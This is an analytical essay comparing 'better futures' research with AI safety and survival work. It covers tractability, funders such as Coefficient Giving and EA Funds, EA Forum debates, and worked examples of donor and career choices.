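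The comparison with AI safety is also weakest where the case for better futures research most depends on it. AI safety could draw on people's fear of death, but MacAskill and Trammell themselves say that most of Flourishing has no similar motive behind it. AI safety researchers also got capable language models to experiment on. Researchers who study AI values or AI welfare can use the same models, but those who study how to divide up other star systems will have nothing comparable for a long time.

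The AI safety example also suffers from selection bias, since AI safety comes to mind because it grew. MacAskill and Trammell add work on engineered pathogens as another success, but to estimate how often a seemingly intractable subject becomes tractable, you would also have to count the subjects that a few enthusiasts took up and later dropped, and those are hard to find.

### Small versions that researchers can work on now

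AI safety researchers can't experiment on a superintelligence, so they work on what Forethought calls "baby" versions of the problem. For example, mechanistic interpretability studies what happens inside a neural network. It helps people understand today's models and may later help them align much more capable ones. Forethought suggests taking the same approach to three parts of better futures.

The most convincing of these is the choice of target values for AI. The large version is the question of what a superintelligence should aim at, and the small version is what goals or values to give current systems. Companies have to answer the small question every time they train a model, so a good answer is useful immediately. Researchers can test whether a model behaves as its designers intended, but not whether values that work well in a chatbot would lead a superintelligence to build a good civilisation.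 Alignment researchers face the same gap between current systems and the ones they worry about, so this isn't a reason to prefer AI safety.

AI's effect on public reasoning is harder to judge. MacAskill and Trammell think current worries about it are often misguided or overblown, but that the effect could become critically important as AI improves. People might use AI to entrench what they already believe, fall for false ideas that spread well, or fail to keep up with events. They might also use it to become more curious and better informed. Researchers can already measure whether a tool leaves its users knowing more, but the results may not hold for much more persuasive systems in a society where everyone relies on them.

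The small version of space governance is deciding who has rights over asteroid mining, and its value depends mostly on whether later governments follow the precedent. By contrast, an interpretability method that works on later models doesn't require anyone to feel bound by it. A donor who funds research on AI values could therefore reasonably assume that it is about 10 times less tractable than survival work, but for space governance a factor of 100 or more seems more accurate.

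## How funders, researchers and career advisers use the comparison

Coefficient Giving, which provides more than half of the money for survival work, funds some better-futures subjects and leaves others to other donors. In Forethought's *Supplement*, MacAskill and Trammell claim that Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, "would not want to fund" many of these subjects. They give this as a reason for people who care about better futures to build up their own money.

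### What Coefficient Giving funds

Coefficient's stated scope is wider than that remark suggests. Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund* summarises the fund's aims as reducing the risk of global catastrophe and helping society prepare for major advances in AI. The second aim could cover a lot of better-futures work. The scheme described in *Capacity-building grants for AI risk* also takes applications from fields as different as alignment and economics. Project Tailwind is much narrower, since it considers only catastrophic risks from AI. Several programmes could therefore fund a proposal on AI-enabled coups, but hardly any would suit one on who should own other star systems.

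Coefficient's record is mixed too. It helps fund the Center on Long-Term Risk and recommends Forethought to other donors, although Good Ventures turned Forethought down. The phrase "would not want to fund" seems too strong for work on s-risks, and possibly for work on digital minds, but about right for Forethought.

Coefficient's staff could soon point more donors to groups that Good Ventures won't support. Manifund reports that Coefficient is recruiting donors who give more than $250,000 a year, and that in October 2026 it appointed a managing director to expand its advice to major philanthropists.

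Other donors' money does more good where Coefficient doesn't give, because it is less likely to replace a grant that Coefficient would have made. Suppose a safety group needs $1 million, and there is an 80% chance that Coefficient would pay if nobody else did. If Coefficient spends the money it saves on something half as good, another donor who pays the $1 million achieves only 60% of what the grant appears to achieve. A donor to a group that no other funder would support achieves all of it.

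On these numbers, the advantage is a factor of 1.7, and it could exceed 2 only if Coefficient found a worse use for the money it saved. That is small compared with a funding gap of 40 times or more.

### Smaller funders

The new Transformative AI Fund's priorities include "post-AGI governance", EA Funds' term for how to run a world that already has human-level AI. The fund expects to make few grants on flourishing futures and digital sentience because it anticipates fewer applications in those areas, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*.

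This suggests that better-futures work may be short of people with fundable plans as well as money. If so, doubling the funding on offer won't double the amount of work done.

The other routes vary a lot by subject. Someone who studies concentrated power can send the GTR AI Safety Fund a one-to-three-page proposal and expect initial feedback within 21 days. Macroscopic lists AI welfare among its interests, but according to Manifund, it doesn't respond to most proposals and finds most of its grantees itself. Lightcone Commons and Manifund's own platform are more open to applications.

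### The weight 80,000 Hours gives to neglect

80,000 Hours gives neglectedness the same weight as scale, so a tenfold difference in either adds two points to a problem's score. In 2026, AI safety had 40 to 150 times as much money as better futures, depending on the topic, which would give better futures 3.2 to 4.4 more points for neglectedness. AI safety had 9 to 34 times as many people, which would give better futures only 1.9 to 3.1 more points.

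Subtracting two to four points for MacAskill and Trammell's estimate of tractability leaves a close call by 80,000 Hours' standards. Neglect alone therefore shouldn't persuade anyone to change careers, and the case for doing so still depends on scale.

### What the EA Forum asked its users

Tremlett (2025), in *Announcing*, described the plan for the March 2025 debate week. The statement for debate was that reducing "the chance of our extinction" is better than improving the futures in which we survive. Users would be able to place their avatars on a banner on the Forum's front page, along an axis from "strong disagree" to "strong agree", and attach comments.

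The votes are hard to interpret because a footnote defined "our" as Earth-originating intelligent life. Under this definition, an AI that kills everyone and builds its own civilisation doesn't cause extinction. Someone who wanted every spare dollar spent on preventing AI takeover could therefore have voted "strong disagree", and so could someone who wanted the money spent on digital minds. Anyone who thought total extinction very unlikely this century could also have voted that way, since they would see little risk to reduce.

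The comments are more useful than the avatar positions. One voter in the *Discussion thread existential choices debate week* thought that a lot of work affects both extinction risk and the value of futures, and that the question therefore gave little guidance on what to do. The voter also expected literal extinction to come mostly from future wars. Another pointed out that everyday policy work on global catastrophes covers many threats short of extinction. David Manheim questioned whether anyone can increase the value of futures at all, and his post drew 23 comments, according to *Existential Choices Debate Week*.

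The April 2026 week consisted of reading and questions. One participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* argued for pausing AI development immediately. They reasoned that many chances to improve the future arise early in the transition to advanced AI and few people are working on them, so each month without a pause wastes some of those chances. Another participant replied that a pause might do ten times as much good once AI systems could help with the research. The first participant answered that AI might stay bad at philosophy, where feedback is slow and training data is scarce, and might even set the subject back by persuading people of plausible nonsense.

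Moorhouse defended space governance while agreeing with critics that treaties probably wouldn't hold. He argued that satellites and orbital data centres could affect how AGI develops, and that large-scale expansion into space might take decades rather than centuries. Even so, he didn't think space governance should be effective altruism's next big cause.

A third discussion was about whether to aim for the best futures or to improve the ones we are likely to get. A participant worried that someone who aims at a tiny target and misses may end up with nothing. Moorhouse hoped the two approaches would lead to similar work, since concentrated power looks bad under both. He also said longtermism rarely determines which topics he would prioritise at Forethought, because most of them could matter enormously within our lifetimes. That makes the topics easier to defend, but it also makes ordinary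 funders more likely to take them up eventually.

We can't infer from either week what longtermists in general believe, let alone the public. The voters were Forum readers who cared enough about the question to answer it, and their avatars counted the same however much money they controlled. The 2026 discussion was also small. Early in the week, the thread had 40 points and seven comments, and five of the six reposted essays had no comments (EA Forum, 2026). By comparison, a request for art with "EA vibes" had 81 points and 15 comments. The essays had been available for eight months by then, so they may have drawn few comments only because interested people had already read them.

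### A mixed portfolio

One participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* asked how far longtermists are from the best allocation of their resources, and whether they should radically cut spending on biological or nuclear risks. MacAskill and Trammell recommend significant work on both Surviving and Flourishing, but don't say how much. They reason partly that the value of the future depends on the product of the two, and that the projects that raise a product most are unlikely to be the ones that raise a single factor most.

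In the logarithmic model, each doubling of a field's resources solves a constant share of its problem. If that holds, the best split gives each field money roughly in proportion to its scale times its tractability.

| Assumptions | Best share for better-futures work |
|---|---|
| Scale 100 times greater, tractability 10 times lower | 91% |
| Scale 100 times greater, tractability 100 times lower | 50% |
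| Scale 36 times greater, tractability 100 times lower | 26% |
| The same, but nothing done today can affect nine tenths of the shortfall | 3.5% |
| Scale 1.9 times greater, tractability 100 times lower | 1.9% |

When counted by topic, better-futures work gets between 0.7% and 2.4% of the combined funding in 2026. It should get more under most of these assumptions, but someone fairly optimistic about Flourishing could think the present split is about right (see the last row).

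These shares are for the whole community. A donor who thinks better futures should get 26% and sees it getting 2% should give it all of their own donations, rather than 26% of them, until enough other people have closed the gap.

MacAskill and Trammell call better-futures work "highly inchoate" and don't ask funders to move half their money to it now. They think the most important task is to make the work more tractable, either by researching which strategies are promising or by founding organisations. In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill expects many of his own proposals to turn out to be misguided or even harmful on closer study, and warns that some may conflict with reducing existential risk.

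Career advisers tell many people to build up skills, connections or savings until there are more openings in better futures research. They advise many others to keep working on existential risk, because those people are much better at it.

### How fast the field could grow

A field of 44 to 123 people can't turn a very large sum into good research in one year, because new researchers need supervision. Suppose a quarter of those people can supervise, and each takes on two newcomers a year. The field would grow by half, or 22 to 62 people, at a cost of $7 million to $20 million. If 1% of the new Anthropic money went to better futures, that would be $72 million a year, about four to ten times what the field could spend on new staff in the first year.

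Some organisations grow much faster. According to Manifund, BlueDot went from six people to 20 in six months and plans to reach about 50 within another year. But BlueDot trains people and makes grants, and repeating a course is easier than finding another senior philosopher.

Donors could wait instead. Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* is a conversation between MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson about early-stage research. They suggest that investors who take advanced AI seriously might multiply their money by 10 to 100, and that AI workers could then solve the hiring problem. They also worry that overspending attracts grifters, that savers' values may drift, and that good philanthropy may require years of practical experience that AI labour can't shorten. They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

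### A donor with $1 million

Suppose a donor has to choose between an established safety group and a new better-futures group. The $1 million would pay for about three people for a year at the new group. The donor makes these assumptions:

- Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, so Flourishing is 36 times greater in scale.
- Survival work gets 50 times as much money.
- Better-futures work is 100 times less tractable.
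- The new group has a 40% chance of becoming competent, achieves nothing otherwise, and spends a quarter of the money on setting up.
- Coefficient has an 80% chance of funding the safety group anyway, and would otherwise spend the money on something half as good.

A dollar of typical better-futures work then does 18 times as much good as a dollar of survival work (36 × 50 ÷ 100). The new group's risk of failure and set-up costs reduce this to 5.4. The safety grant is worth 0.6 on the same scale because it partly replaces Coefficient's money, so a dollar given to the new group does nine times as much good.

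| Estimate | Starting value | Safety becomes the better choice if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 10% | above 50% |
| Surviving | 80% | below 31% |
| Gap in money | 50 times | below 5.6 times |
| Tractability of better futures | 100 times lower | more than 900 times lower |
| Chance that the new group succeeds | 40% | below 4.4% |

Each row changes one estimate and keeps the others fixed. Changing the chance that Coefficient would pay can't reverse the choice, because the new group would still be ahead by a factor of 5.4 even if that chance were zero.

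Several modest changes together can remove the new group's advantage, however. If Flourishing is 20%, the funding gap is 25-fold and the new group has a 20% chance of success, the two grants are equally valuable. One larger change is also enough. If nothing done today can affect nine tenths of the shortfall in Flourishing, the factor of nine falls to 0.9, and the safety group is slightly better.

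That last estimate is probably the one to examine first. The donor could ask the new group which decision its research would change, who will make that decision and when, and why nobody could undo it later. If the group has no good answers, a large funding gap is a poor reason to give. Even if it does, the donor can limit the risk by giving enough at the start to hire a small team and the rest once the group has a competent leader.

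### A philosopher choosing a field

Suppose a philosopher with a doctorate in ethics has offers from a digital minds group and from an AI governance team at a safety group. The relevant gap is in people, so assume survival work has 20 times as many. With the same scale and tractability as before, an extra researcher does 7.2 times as much good in better futures as in survival work. If the philosopher's training would also make them twice as productive in better futures, the advantage is 14.4 times.

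But the philosopher adds a whole researcher only if the job would otherwise go unfilled. Suppose the digital minds group has a runner-up who would do 90% as well, while the governance team has nobody else suitable. The philosopher then adds a tenth of a researcher to the digital minds group and a full one to the governance team, which reduces the advantage to 1.44. If nothing done today can affect nine tenths of the shortfall, the advantage falls further, to 0.14, and safety is about seven times better.

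If the governance team also had a runner-up who was 90% as good, this adjustment would disappear. The philosopher can find out by asking both groups whom they would hire instead. Many people finish AI safety fellowships, so competition for junior posts may be fierce, but experienced researchers are scarce.

Personal fit often decides such cases because the other estimates can easily put the two fields close together. If safety has an advantage of 1.44, the philosopher should choose it if they would be equally productive in both jobs, but choose better futures if they would be twice as productive there. MacAskill and Trammell think better-futures work suits people who can move between abstract theory and concrete projects, tolerate a messy field and take unusual ethical ideas such as digital rights seriously. Moorhouse adds that a researcher at Forethought needs to understand the fundamentals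 of AI but not the technical details of language models.

If the digital minds group withdrew its offer, the philosopher could take the governance job and learn how companies and ministries make decisions about AI. BlueDot offers up to $200,000 to people who switch to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. To fund an independent project on digital minds, the philosopher could apply to the Transformative AI Fund, whose grants are typically $10,000 to $150,000.
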